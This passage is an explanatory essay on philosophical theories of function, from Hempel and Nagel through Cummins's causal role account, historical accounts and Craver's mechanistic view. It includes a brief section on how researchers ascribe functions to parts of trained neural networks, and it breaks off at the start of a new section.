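# The function of a component: causal role and mechanistic role accounts

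## What is being asked when a part is said to have a function

In the philosophy of science, the function of a component is what it does for the system that contains it. For example, a physiologist might say that the heart's function is to pump blood. Biologists ascribe functions to organs and molecules, engineers to machine parts, anthropologists to rituals, and, more recently, computer scientists to parts of artificial neural networks. Philosophers have disagreed for more than sixty years about what makes a statement about function true and what it explains.

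In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) proposed the causal role account, on which a part's function is the capacity that scientists cite to explain what the whole system can do. On Carl Craver's (2001) mechanistic role account, a full statement of the function must also include how the part fits into the organisation of a mechanism, which is roughly a set of parts whose joint activity produces something. Both are easier to understand in light of earlier accounts, nearly all of which use the heart as their first example.

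### Pumping and thumping

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular and come from the same contractions, and the sound is useful to doctors. Yet physiologists call pumping the heart's function and treat the sound as a by-product. They would have no grounds for this distinction if "function" simply meant "effect".

Carl Hempel (1959), in *The Logic of Functional Analysis*, started from this puzzle. Wesley Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, explains Hempel's answer that circulation supplies the body with nourishment and removes waste, both of which the organism needs to work properly, while the heart's sound meets no such need. On this view, a function is an effect that meets some need of the system.

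That makes a lot depend on what "work properly" means. It can't simply mean keeping the organism alive and healthy, because that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect to be a function. Ron McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, points out that in some species of salmon, the reproductive system kills the fish when it works exactly as it should. Adrenaline secretion helps overweight people lose harmful fat, which is good for their health, but nobody thinks that is what adrenaline is for. Anyone who wants to separate functions from mere effects therefore needs another way to say which of the whole system's activities count.

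### Why it is there, and what it does

A second difficulty is that someone who asks about the function of a part may want to know either why the part is there or what it does for the system. These questions are easy to confuse because, for things that people make, one sentence often answers both.

Cummins illustrates this with a sundial. The upright piece in the middle, the gnomon, casts a shadow on the dial and so shows the time. This explains why the gnomon is there, since somebody put it there for that reason. But suppose that an ancient building collapsed, a large fragment of stone lodged upright in a mosaic of the zodiac, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. The stone does for them just what a gnomon does, but it is there because the building collapsed, not because it shows the time.

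Hearts and chlorophyll have no maker whose reasons could explain their presence. Hempel and his contemporary Ernest Nagel still assumed that a statement of function, if it explains anything, explains why the part is present. Cummins complains that almost everyone writing on the subject assumed this and hardly anyone defended it.

Biologists can look for functions without making this assumption. Peter McLaughlin (2000), in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, describes two ways of looking for them. A biologist can start from a structure in the cell, such as the mitochondrion, and find out what it contributes, or start from energy conversion and search for whatever structure carries it out. McLaughlin notes that this is an uncontroversial way to learn how a system works. The problem arises when someone offers the result as the reason cells have mitochondria.

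### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel had a strict idea of what an explanation is. In 1948 he and Paul Oppenheim had laid down what philosophers call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"). To explain a fact is to deduce it. The argument must be valid, its premises must be true and have empirical content, and at least one of them must be a general law. Hempel then tried to fit the heart into this mould. With his letters filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

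1. This animal is working adequately in its usual conditions.
2. An animal of this sort works adequately in those conditions only if something keeps its tissues supplied and clears their waste.
3. If the animal had a beating heart, its tissues would get their supplies and lose their waste.
4. Therefore the animal has a beating heart.

The conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 and 2 establish that supply and clearance occur. By premise 3, a heart is sufficient for them, but something else could be producing them instead. Inferring H from "if H then N" and N is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

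The argument becomes valid if premise 3 is changed to "the tissues get their supplies and lose their waste *only if* the animal has a beating heart", but the new premise is false, because surgeons keep blood moving with artificial pumps. So the argument is invalid if its premise is that the part is sufficient for its effect, and it rests on a falsehood if its premise is that the part is necessary. Hempel saw that a weaker conclusion, that the animal probably has a heart, would not follow either, since the original premises do not make a heart likely.

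The underlying problem is called the problem of functional equivalents. Salmon's example is the jackrabbit, which lives in hot country and sheds heat through its large ears, whereas dogs pant and humans sweat. From the fact that an animal must cool itself, we can deduce only that it has some means of cooling, not that it has large ears. Cummins makes the same point about circulation, from which we can infer that something circulates the blood but not that a heart does. Adding the premise that the heart is a blood circulator makes the inference to a heart possible, but only by bringing back the kind of statement that needed analysing.

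Hempel concluded that functional analysis is at best a guide to discovery and does not qualify as explanation. Salmon accepts that Hempel's reasoning is valid but argues that not all explanations have to be arguments of the sort Hempel demanded, because physiologists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists regularly give legitimate functional explanations. One anthropological example is a rain dance that never brings rain but survives because it holds a community together in hard times. Salmon's response is reasonable if one is surer of the science than of the 1948 model, as most people now would be. But it leaves open what functional explanations are, if they are not deductions of a part's presence.

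### Nagel and the left kidney

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel thought the repaired argument could be saved. His main example was chlorophyll. He took the claim that the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise to mean that plants photosynthesise only if they have chlorophyll. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the general form: systems with organisation C, in environment E, carry out process P; such a system without part A does not carry out P; hence such a system must have A.

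Nagel's translation is attractive because it gets rid of purposes. Aristotle had explained organs by what they are for, but after the scientific revolution such purposes seemed embarrassing. The translation leaves only a claim about a necessary condition, the kind of claim any chemist might make.

The clauses about organisation and environment also let Nagel answer Hempel. Nagel's claim was about actual green plants, none of which, as far as anyone knew, lived without chlorophyll. He did not claim that no conceivable device could replace it. He can give the same answer about the heart, since in a human being at the present stage of evolution, with no heart-lung machine attached, blood circulates only if the heart is beating.

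Cummins replies with the example of kidneys. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney does not need the left one, and having a healthy right kidney is normal. If only the pair had a function, as a defender of Nagel might say, then anatomists who at first knew only of the left kidney would have been wrong in everything they said about its function, which is absurd. Brains raise the same difficulty, because some mechanisms are duplicated across the two hemispheres. Researchers can be confident of what one of these mechanisms does without knowing exactly under what conditions the animal would depend on it.

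I see no good way around this problem for the necessary-condition reading, because redundancy is common in living things and a part with a backup still has its function.

Even when a part is necessary for an activity, deducing the part's presence from the activity does not explain why the part is there. A botanist who sees photosynthesis has good evidence that chlorophyll is present, but this inference does not explain how the chlorophyll came to be there.

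### Wright and the appeal to history

Larry Wright (1973), in *Functions*, analyzed a part's function in terms of how the part came to be there. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts exist today because they pump, not because they thump, so Wright can exclude the sound without a list of healthy activities. The made sundial also passes the test, because of its maker's intentions. Twenty years later, Peter Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article had "decisively re-oriented" the debate. Philosophers call accounts of this type etiological, from the Greek for "cause".

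Saying that a heart exists because it pumps seems to get the order wrong, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. McClamrock answers by distinguishing the individual heart from the kind. A heart's own pumping does not explain how that heart arose, but the pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners survive and breed, which spread the genetic plan for hearts. Natural selection explains only why a mutation lasted, not why it first appeared. Later writers used this idea to define a part's selected effect function as the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that kind. The idea also handles the awkward cases above. The salmon's reproductive system is fatal to the salmon but kept the lineage going, whereas burning off surplus fat probably did little for ancestors who seldom died of obesity.

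In the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, William Harvey worked out what the heart does, and critics have objected that he cannot have had selection in mind. A defender can reply that people were familiar with water long before they knew its chemistry, and that an account of what makes a statement true need not describe what its speakers think. Cummins has a harder case, in which a hollow left in a rock by a glacier is now used to hold holy water. McClamrock replies that the glacier explains the hollow, while the hollow's usefulness explains the rock's place in the ritual. This reply works, but only if "there" means a position in a social practice rather than a position on the ground.

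Appealing to a trait's history does not solve the problem of functional equivalents either. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* extends Hempel's problem to etiological accounts, arguing that a function can explain why a trait is widespread only if it explains why that trait, and not another with the same effect, became widespread. Pumping alone cannot explain this for the heart, because a different pump would have pumped too. The explanation must also include which variants were available for selection. Even a complete history of selection would not explain how the heart, valves and vessels together keep the blood moving now.

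### Parts that nobody designed

The gap between the two questions now matters in practice for trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's size, its general layout and the examples it learns from. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, billions of them in a large language model, to reduce its errors. No engineer decides what any particular part will do, yet researchers who study the finished network report that one part copies a name and another tracks a quotation mark. They need some other standard for judging such a report correct, because they cannot check it against a designer's intentions, as they could with a sundial, and often have no record of how the part developed during training.

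A *neuron* in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple mathematical function to the total and passes on a single number. A *layer* is a stage of the calculation in which many units work on the output of earlier stages. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into words or pieces of words and carry a long list of numbers for each position through the layers. An *attention head* in a transformer moves information between positions. For each position, it combines information from the available positions in different proportions and brings over the mixture.

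At the end, the network gives every possible next word a raw score, its *logit*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, in such a way that the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

z(A) − z(B) = ln [p(A) / p(B)]

If a model's logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than its logit for "Rome" after "The capital of France is", then "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome" to be the next token. Researchers often measure a part's contribution by how much it changes this difference between logits.

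Researchers study learned features and circuits as well as neurons and heads. A *learned feature* is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that researchers treat as one unit, although it often spreads over many neurons. An example would be a pattern that grows strong whenever the text is in French. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task.

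To test such proposals, researchers interfere with the network. In *ablation*, they remove a component or replace its output, for instance with zero or with its average over many texts, and measure what changes. This tests something close to Nagel's necessary condition, so it has the same problem as the kidney example, where removing only the left kidney might leave the blood nearly as clean as before. In *activation patching*, researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input. For example, they run the network on the sentence about France, record one component's activity, and substitute that recording while the network processes "The capital of Italy is". If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the component's activity carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

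## 1975 to 2000: function as a capacity that explains a system's capacity

Cummins thought that Hempel, Nagel and Wright had all started from two mistaken assumptions. The first was that a function explains why a part is there. The second was that a part performs its function by having effects that help maintain some activity or condition of the system containing it. He developed his own account from his reasons for rejecting them.

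### What a function explains

We cannot deduce from an animal's clean blood that it has a left kidney, but Cummins saw that the deduction works in the other direction. Vertebrates with a beating heart, connected in the usual way, circulate their blood. This animal has such a heart, so its blood circulates. By the same form of argument, we can deduce from a working left kidney that waste is removed. The spare kidney doesn't undermine the argument, because no premise requires the left one to be indispensable. On this view, a part's function helps explain what the containing system does, and the explanation takes the part's presence as given.

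Cummins also explained why so many people had this backwards. They had mistaken the inference from photosynthesis to chlorophyll for an explanation of why chlorophyll is there. We can infer that a plant contains chlorophyll from the fact that it photosynthesizes, but only because chlorophyll is already part of the best explanation of photosynthesis.

Cummins argued that a component's function does not explain its presence, even when natural selection has favored organisms that have the component. Freshwater protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, constantly take in water by osmosis, and they would burst if a structure called the contractile vacuole did not expel it. Those that survive leave descendants with vacuoles. But Cummins pointed out that some marine protozoans also have contractile vacuoles, although they face the opposite problem with water. In both cases, he argued, the organism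 has a vacuole because its genetic plan specifies one. He held that natural selection can eliminate such plans but cannot change them, and that they do not mutate in response to what vacuoles are good for.

McClamrock's answer for hearts also works for vacuoles, since weeding out alone makes the effects of earlier vacuoles part of the reason that protozoans have them now. But this does not refute Cummins's positive claim, which McClamrock accepts, that functional analysis mainly serves to explain what a system can do through the simpler capacities of its parts. Cummins added that any claim about survival value depends on such an explanation. Nobody could credit the vacuole with keeping protozoans alive without knowing that it expels water.

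The argument from heart to circulation is flawed, however, because vertebrates with beating hearts also produce heart sounds, and an argument of the same form would make those sounds a function of the heart. Hempel and Nagel would have dealt with this by naming a special activity of the whole animal and counting only contributions to that. Cummins pointed out that every effect contributes to something. The heart keeps the circulatory system from being silent, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. So the definition has to specify which activities of the whole count. If they are the functions of the whole, we need to know the function of a protozoan before we can state the function of its vacuole, and protozoans may have none. If they are the activities that help the species survive, the definition may match what evolutionary biologists call functions without explaining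 why they call them that.

Cummins also doubted that contributing to survival was the right condition for having a function. If flying stopped helping pigeons because food was plentiful and the predators had gone, people would still say that a pigeon's wings have the function of enabling it to fly. McClamrock reasonably replies that past contributions to survival count, and flying helped earlier pigeons. But an anatomist could work out how bones and muscles produce flight without knowing whether flight had ever helped any pigeon, and Cummins wanted to describe this kind of work.

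### Two ways to explain a capacity

If a part's function in a system is to pump, it must be able to pump in that system, but a thing can be able to pump without ever serving as a pump. Cummins treated a capacity as a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. A thing has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Not everything dissolves in water, so when something does, some fact about it must explain why.

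Sometimes scientists explain a disposition by bringing it under a law that holds for things in general, which Cummins called subsumption. His example was "elevancy", the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's word for the tendency of some objects to rise in water of their own accord. Take an object of mass m that keeps water out of a volume V, and let ρ be the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes the object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, which is ρVg. Gravity pulls it down with a force of mg. The net upward force is therefore

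f = (ρV − m)g

and this is positive whenever m/V is less than ρ. For a one-litre block with a mass of 600 grams it comes to about 3.9 newtons, so the block rises when a hand lets it go. Nobody had to divide the block into parts to find this out.

Explaining a factory's capacity to produce cars takes a different strategy, which Cummins called the analytical strategy. An assembly line divides the work into separate tasks, and the workers or machines at each point have the capacity to do one of them. When they do their tasks in the right order, the line produces a car. Cummins called this order a "program", by which he meant any organisation that someone could set out in a flow chart. A worker who fits doors can also whistle, but fitting doors is the worker's function on the line because we cite it to explain how the line makes cars. If the line also makes trailers without doors, fitting doors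 does not help explain that capacity, though another of the worker's skills might.

Biologists use the two strategies together. They divide an organism into systems, such as the circulatory and digestive systems, then break down what each system does into what its organs do, and so on until they reach capacities simple enough for general laws to explain. Cummins argues that talk of functions belongs to the analytical strategy and is useful only where that strategy is useful.

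### The formula, and colour vision as an example

Cummins put this into a definition, which he numbered (9). In slightly different words, it runs:

The function of x in s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if

1. x can φ in s, and
2. A explains s's capacity to ψ appropriately and adequately, and part of what A cites is x's capacity to φ in s.

Here s is the containing system and x is one of its components. The Greek letters stand for verbs, with ψ (psi) for what the whole system can do and φ (phi) for what the component can do. A is the explanation that links the two. In the usual example, s is the circulatory system, x is the heart, ψ is "carry food, oxygen and waste around the body", φ is "pump", and A is the account in a physiology textbook.

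Cummins's definition is unusual in making a component's function relative to an analysis, A. People overlook this because they nearly always have the same analysis of the heart in mind. The boundaries of the system also depend on the analysis. Glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but Cummins says they are part of the nervous system, rather than merely an aid to it, only if their capacities help to explain how the animal responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. An organism has a function only if it belongs to something larger, as a bee belongs to a hive, although biologists can still analyse any organism into parts that have functions.

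The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* applies the account to colour vision. The system s is the human visual system, and the capacity ψ is to perceive the colours of objects. The components and their capacities are these:

| Component (x) | Its capacity (φ) |
|---|---|
| Three kinds of cone cell in the retina | Each kind responds to light, but more strongly to some wavelengths than to others |
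| Connections between cells in the retina | Combine the responses of the three kinds into one distinctive signal |
| Nerve fibres from the eye | Carry the signal to the brain |
| Visual cortex | Produces a colour perception from the signal |

The program is the order in which these capacities are exercised: light reaches the cones, the retina combines their outputs, the nerve carries the result, and the cortex responds to it. The retina must combine the outputs because no single kind of cone can distinguish colours. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind gives a response of 0.8 per unit of green light and 0.2 per unit of red. Its output is then 0.8 for both a dim green lamp that gives one unit and a bright red lamp that gives four. A second kind, with responses of 0.6 and 0.05 per unit, gives 0.6 for the green lamp and 0.2 for the red. The retina can distinguish the lamps by colour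 only if it compares the outputs of the two kinds.

So the function of the cones, relative to this analysis, is to respond differently to different wavelengths. The analysis can then be repeated one level down, with the cone as the containing system. A cone responds to light because it contains a pigment in which vitamin A and certain proteins change when light strikes them. From about this point down, the explanation relies on general laws of chemistry.

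An analysis of this kind need not mention parts. Cummins imagined someone ignorant of cooking who bakes a cake by following a recipe. We explain the cook's ability to bake by citing the cook's other abilities, such as stirring and pouring, and the recipe is the program that organizes them. We speak of the function of stirring, which may be to keep the mixture from sticking to the pan, but it would be odd to call stirring a function of the cook. Cummins gave a separate formula for such cases.

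In his 1983 book, *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, Cummins separated two jobs more sharply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a researcher first analyses the capacity into simpler capacities and then shows which physical structures have them. The jobs are independent, although a complete explanation needs both. Electrical engineers do only the analysis when they draw a circuit diagram, since each symbol stands for any object with the right capacity. But until someone has also found the structures, we cannot use the analysis to assign a function to any particular component. For example, a psychologist might be right that people recognise words by using a stored list of spellings, without knowing what any piece of brain tissue contributes.

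### The heart as a noise-maker

The formula depends heavily on the words "appropriately and adequately", and Cummins tested it on a difficult case of his own invention. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system constantly makes some sound, and together these sounds produce a general noise that can vary in volume and tempo. The heart supplies the throb, and the noise can speed up because the heart can beat faster. This explanation is true, and it explains a capacity of the whole by citing a capacity of a part. The question is whether it follows that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound of varying tempo.

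Cummins answered by asking when an analysis is worth having. He proposed that its interest grows with three things:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain;
- how far they differ from it in type;
- how complex an organisation the analysis attributes to the system.

These tend to rise and fall together, because the parts need a lot of organisation when what the whole does is very different from what they do.

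The analysis of the noise does badly on all three criteria. Throbbing at various rates is about as sophisticated as producing a noise that throbs at various rates. Both capacities are of the same type, since both consist in making sound. There is hardly any organisation, because the sounds just add up. The analysis of oxygen transport does better. The heart only squeezes, which is cruder than delivering oxygen to every tissue in the body and a different type of capacity. Squeezing leads to delivery only because valves keep the blood moving one way, the blood passes through the lungs before it goes out to the body, and the vessels branch until their walls are thin enough for oxygen to get through.

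Cummins compared this with solving problems and ringing bells. A person and a machine might solve a logic problem by the same program, even though they are made of entirely different materials, and the program would then explain most of how they solve it. A bell and a synthesiser may make similar sounds, but nobody expects the same explanation to cover both. The bell has no organisation of capacities to analyse, and general laws of vibration explain its sound.

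Because sophistication, difference in type and complexity all come in degrees, talk of functions can be more or less appropriate. Cummins conceded that there was no sharp line and that this might be "philosophically disappointing". He also allowed that calling the heart a "noise-maker" would not sound odd if some psychological explanation made use of its thumping.

Readers have disagreed about how much Cummins conceded. Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, takes functions on this account to depend on what the investigator wants to explain, so that for someone studying circulatory sounds, the heart's function would be to thump. The formula does allow this. But Cummins also wrote that the availability of the sound analysis should not support the claim that thumping is the heart's function, which suggests that he expected his three measures to do more than rate how interesting an explanation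 is. It is hard to see how they could without a threshold, since an analysis that scores very low is still an analysis. If that analysis is correct, only the word "appropriately" in the formula could rule out making noise as a function of the heart.

### Clouds, continents and a heart's weight

Critics have mostly argued that the account gives functions to things that have none. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the example of clouds. Clouds make rain, rain keeps the soil moist, and the water cycle as a whole has the capacity to keep vegetation growing. On this account, clouds would have the function of making rain, although they are not for anything. Karen Neander cited the plates of the Earth's crust, whose movements help to explain earthquakes, and Elliott Sober noted that the heart's mass contributes to an animal's weight. Another well-known case, which the Internet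 Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Paul Griffiths, is a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve.

Amundson and Lauder (1994), a philosopher and a biologist, gave the strongest defence against these examples in *Function Without Purpose* by returning to the three measures. Plate movements are not obviously simpler than earthquakes or different in type, and an animal's weight is just the sum of the weights of its parts. An analysis of either would have no interest by Cummins's own standards, and scientists do not produce such analyses outside the study of organisms and artefacts. The same reply works for the dirt, whose capacity to block the flow is neither less complex than the pipe's capacity to control it nor very different in kind.

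This is convincing for the weight of the heart but seems less so for clouds. Evaporation, condensation, rainfall and run-off are different sorts of process, each simpler than the continuous watering of a continent, and they have to occur in a certain order, which a hydrologist could draw as a flow chart. The claim that scientists do not ascribe functions in such systems is also too strong, since ecologists regularly speak of the functions of species in ecosystems, and an ecosystem is neither an organism nor an artefact. Morrow (2022), in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, notes that ecologists count only some of a species' activities as functions. She keeps the causal role approach but adds a condition of counterfactual sensitivity, which concerns what would have happened in different circumstances, and argues that it removes the excess functions. If ecologists need an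 extra condition, Cummins's measures were probably not enough.

### Hearts that cannot pump

Another objection concerns parts that fail. The formula's first clause requires a part with the function of pumping to be capable of pumping, so a heart too diseased to pump does not have that function. But doctors say that such a heart is malfunctioning, and they mean that it has a function and is failing to perform it.

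Millikan's central argument was that purposes sometimes go unfulfilled, so an account of function in the sense of purpose can't require that a thing be able to perform its function. A can opener may be so badly made that it can't open a can, but its function is still to open cans. A bird's mating display may attract no mate. Cummins had already remarked in a footnote that people might say the function of a safety device is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent any. He attributed such talk to the intentions of designers and users, and set it aside because brains and organisms have no designers for a scientist to consult.

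Millikan instead defines function by history. Roughly, a thing has F as its *proper function*, in her term, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and exists partly because they did F. Hearts meet this condition. The second is that it was produced by something whose function is to get F done and which normally does so by making things of this sort. This condition covers new inventions, including bad ones. A can opener that works for nobody can still have a function if its maker produced it while trying to get cans open.

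Neander (1991) gave the standard definition of a selected effect function, which applies only to biology and refers to genes. To be an organ's function, an effect must have helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the organ.

These definitions deal with both objections. Clouds have no function, because today's clouds are not copies of earlier clouds that made rain. The diseased heart has the function of pumping, whatever its present condition, because it descends from hearts that pumped.

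Historical accounts of function also have a strange consequence, which Millikan stated herself. If drifting molecules came together by accident into an exact double of you, the thing in its chest would beat and move blood, but it would not have the function of pumping, because it would not be a copy of any earlier heart. Cummins's account gives the opposite answer, since the double's heart does everything yours does, and most people probably agree with him. Millikan defended her definition by comparing it to the chemist's statement that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Fool's gold looks like gold to people who know what the word means, but it still isn't gold. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex as an animal has ever come about without the right history, so present capacities are a reliable sign of proper functions. They don't define proper functions, just as turning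 litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

She thought Cummins had explained what it is for something to function *as* a pump, the way a rock can function as a paperweight, and she called this notion "highly illuminating". But she thought he had left out what it is for pumping to be a thing's function, in the sense of its purpose.

A defender of causal role functions can partly account for malfunction. Most failing hearts still pump, though less than they should, so they keep the capacity and therefore the function. If a heart has stopped for good, the defender can say that it has lost its function and that calling it defective means comparing it with other hearts. But "less than they should" needs a standard, which the formula does not supply. The comparison also assumes that the stopped organ is still a heart. Neander thought that only selection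 could justify that assumption. She held that most biological categories can be defined only by function, and that no description of shape and structure could distinguish hearts from everything else.

### What anatomists mean by function

Amundson and Lauder began by objecting to a double standard. Millikan and Neander had defended selected effect functions against strange imaginary cases by saying that they aimed to capture a scientific concept and that ordinary usage was irrelevant. But they then used odd-sounding examples, such as the function of clouds, against Cummins. Amundson and Lauder argued that scientific usage should be the test for both sides, and practitioners of at least one science use "function" much as Cummins did.

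Functional anatomy takes its standard vocabulary from a 1965 paper by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, published ten years before Cummins's. They defined the function of a bone or muscle as all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form and can be described without mentioning the animal's environment. They distinguished function from "biological role", which is what the animal uses the structure for in its surroundings. Whether natural selection favoured the structure for that role is a separate question that needs other kinds of evidence. An anatomist can therefore measure form and function in the laboratory without determining the structure's biological role or its history of selection.

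Bock and von Wahlert's account was broader than Cummins's in one respect. Cummins counts only the capacities that some explanation cites as functions, while Bock and von Wahlert included capacities that the animal never uses. An anatomist might study how a muscle behaves at 40 percent of its resting length even though in life it never shortens by more than 10 percent. Unused capacities matter because they may come into use later in evolution. Other anatomists, including Lauder, focus mainly on what a structure does in life.

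Amundson and Lauder's main example is the jaw of a fish that crushes its food. Here s is the jaw, ψ is crushing, x is one muscle, and φ is contracting so as to bring two bones closer together. If the jaw consists of two bones and a strong muscle that forces them together, the muscle's action hardly differs from the crushing, and an analysis adds little. But if the jaw has many parts and crushes with a rolling, grinding motion in three dimensions, the analysis can explain more. In this jaw the muscle is far too weak to crush anything. It pulls in one direction, which moves a bone into a position where the bone can support one part of the motion, at one moment in the cycle, while other muscles act. The muscle's action differs greatly from the crushing, so the analysis scores high on Cummins's measures.

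The anatomist may have picked this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the snails don't appear in the analysis. If the fish also turned out to use its jaws to make mating sounds, anatomists might want to study the muscle under new conditions, but they would not revise what they had already found about its part in crushing.

Amundson and Lauder then turned to Neander's claim about categories, which they called "utterly false". Comparative anatomists sort most body parts by homology, meaning descent from the same part in a common ancestor. "Kneecap" is a functional term, but anatomists call the human bone the "patella", and they use that name even in species where the bone has shrunk too much to cap the knee. The forelimbs of moles, bats and whales are the same part, though moles use them to dig, bats to fly and whales to swim. Anatomists recognise such parts by their connections to neighbouring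 parts, their fine structure and their origin in the embryo. That is how they traced the small bones of the mammalian ear to bones in the jaws of reptiles. If they had sorted by function, they would have put ear bones and jaw bones in separate categories, and Darwin would have lost some of his best evidence for common descent.

Amundson and Lauder granted that some categories are functional, such as "wing", "eye" and "gill", which biologists apply to unrelated structures in unrelated animals. "Heart" is also functional when it covers both snails and people. Within the vertebrates, however, a heart can be identified by its tissue. In mammals, heart muscle cells join at special discs that conduct electricity, and an anatomist could not mistake this tissue for any other. With a microscope, the anatomist could identify even a grossly malformed heart that had never pumped blood.

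This answers Neander's argument about what makes the useless lump a heart, at least for vertebrates, although Neander still thought that biologists classify by selected function more often than Amundson and Lauder allow. It does not answer the rest of the objection from malfunction. Tissue and embryology can establish that something is a heart and that, unlike other hearts, it does not pump, but not that it ought to pump. Amundson and Lauder did not claim otherwise, since they held that causal role functions do not apply to questions of purpose and dysfunction. Defenders of Cummins who want to keep the notion of a defective part therefore need a standard that causal role functions do not supply.

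Selected effect theorists also have a problem with evidence. Biologists can rarely find out what natural selection did to a particular structure millions of years ago, and Amundson and Lauder, one of whom does this research, describe the task as virtually impossible. If "function" meant selected effect, anatomists would seldom be entitled to say what a muscle's function is, yet they do say it, and they support it with measurements of the muscle. A claim about selection can be true even if nobody can establish it, as a defender of selected effects may reply, but people who make a claim confidently, on evidence that has no bearing on selection, are probably not making a claim about selection.

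### One concept or several

By the mid-1990s, philosophers seemed to have been describing two different things that biologists do. Some wanted to prescribe how biologists use the word "function". Robert Brandon thought they should reserve it for the historical meaning, to avoid confusion. Amundson and Lauder replied that evolutionary biologists already have a word for that meaning, "adaptation". In the sense that Brandon and others defend, a trait is an adaptation exactly when selection favoured it for something it did. Biologists could therefore give up the selected effect sense of "function" and say "adaptation" instead, but anatomists have no such substitute for "function".

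Most philosophers settled on pluralism, the view that there is more than one legitimate concept of function. Cusimano and Sterner, in *Integrative Pluralism for Biological Function*, describe how philosophers stopped searching for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions and accepted two main senses, selected effect and causal role. Pluralists disagree about how the two senses are related. Some assign them to different sciences, so that evolutionary biologists use the selected effect sense and molecular biologists use the causal role sense. Justin Garson calls this "between-discipline" pluralism and prefers a "within-discipline" version, in which researchers in the same field use both senses for different problems.

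Cusimano and Sterner think that even this separates the two kinds of function too sharply. Their example is LCT, a gene that helps people digest the sugar in milk. An explanation of why humans kept this gene in the long period before farming has to cite what selection favoured it for, while a description of what its protein does when an adult drinks milk gives a causal role. Biologists need both to explain why the gene's function changed in some populations that took up herding. They have to say what the gene did, what difference it made to the people who carried it, and how that difference led selection to favour a new effect.

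The same thing happens when new proteins evolve. Selection has fitted many proteins so closely to the reaction they speed up that a single mutation cannot give them a new function without making them worse at the old one. Yet biologists find that proteins have repeatedly changed function. This can happen when a copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy can go on making the old protein while mutations alter the other. At first the altered protein has no selected effect function for its new activity, because selection has not yet favoured it for that. It does have a capacity that may contribute to something the cell can do. If this helps the organism to reproduce, selection favours the altered gene, and after enough generations the protein has a new selected effect function. Until then, its causal role is the only function biologists can ascribe to it for its new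 activity, and without it they could not explain how the later function arose.

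## 2000 and 2001: function as a place in a mechanism

A biologist who ascribes a causal role to an altered protein might mean only that it can bind a certain molecule, or that it binds that molecule at a particular place and stage in a process that keeps the cell alive. Cummins's formula allows both meanings. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, accepted the formula but argued that a full statement of a part's function has to include the place and stage. He relied on an account of mechanisms he had co-written a year earlier.

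### What a mechanism is

Biologists usually regard a phenomenon as explained once someone has described the mechanism behind it. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) thought that philosophers had no adequate account of what this involves. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from some starting condition to some finishing condition. Entities are things such as cells and molecules, and activities are what they do to bring about change, such as binding or diffusing. The definition covers much more than machinery that pushes and pulls, although Machamer, Darden and Craver claimed only that it fitted neurobiology and molecular biology.

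Their main example is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases a chemical transmitter, which diffuses across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, changing the voltage across its membrane. If we write the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. The explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

The entities also have to be in suitable positions, and the activities have to happen in the right order and at the right speed. Here position and speed are closely connected. The time that a molecule typically takes to diffuse a distance d is roughly

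t = d² / 2D

where D measures how freely it moves through the fluid. For a small molecule in water, D is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second. Crossing a gap of 20 nanometres then takes less than a millionth of a second, but drifting a millimetre would take more than a quarter of an hour. Two cells a millimetre apart could not signal quickly in this way, even if both had all the right molecules.

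The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that many philosophers now use a looser, minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. This definition omits the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once, such as the chain of events a historian holds responsible for the First World War. Under both definitions, a mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon, and what belongs to it depends on that phenomenon.

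Machamer and colleagues wrote only a few sentences about functions. They defined them as the roles that entities and activities play in a mechanism, and they disliked saying that a heart "has" a function, as though a function were a property like weight. They preferred to say that the heart's function is to pump blood and thereby, with the rest of the circulatory system, to deliver oxygen and nutrients. They also preferred to speak of activities rather than capacities, because we can know that aspirin can relieve headaches only if we know that it does relieve them. Cummins could accept this argument, since it is about how we discover capacities.

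### What Cummins left open

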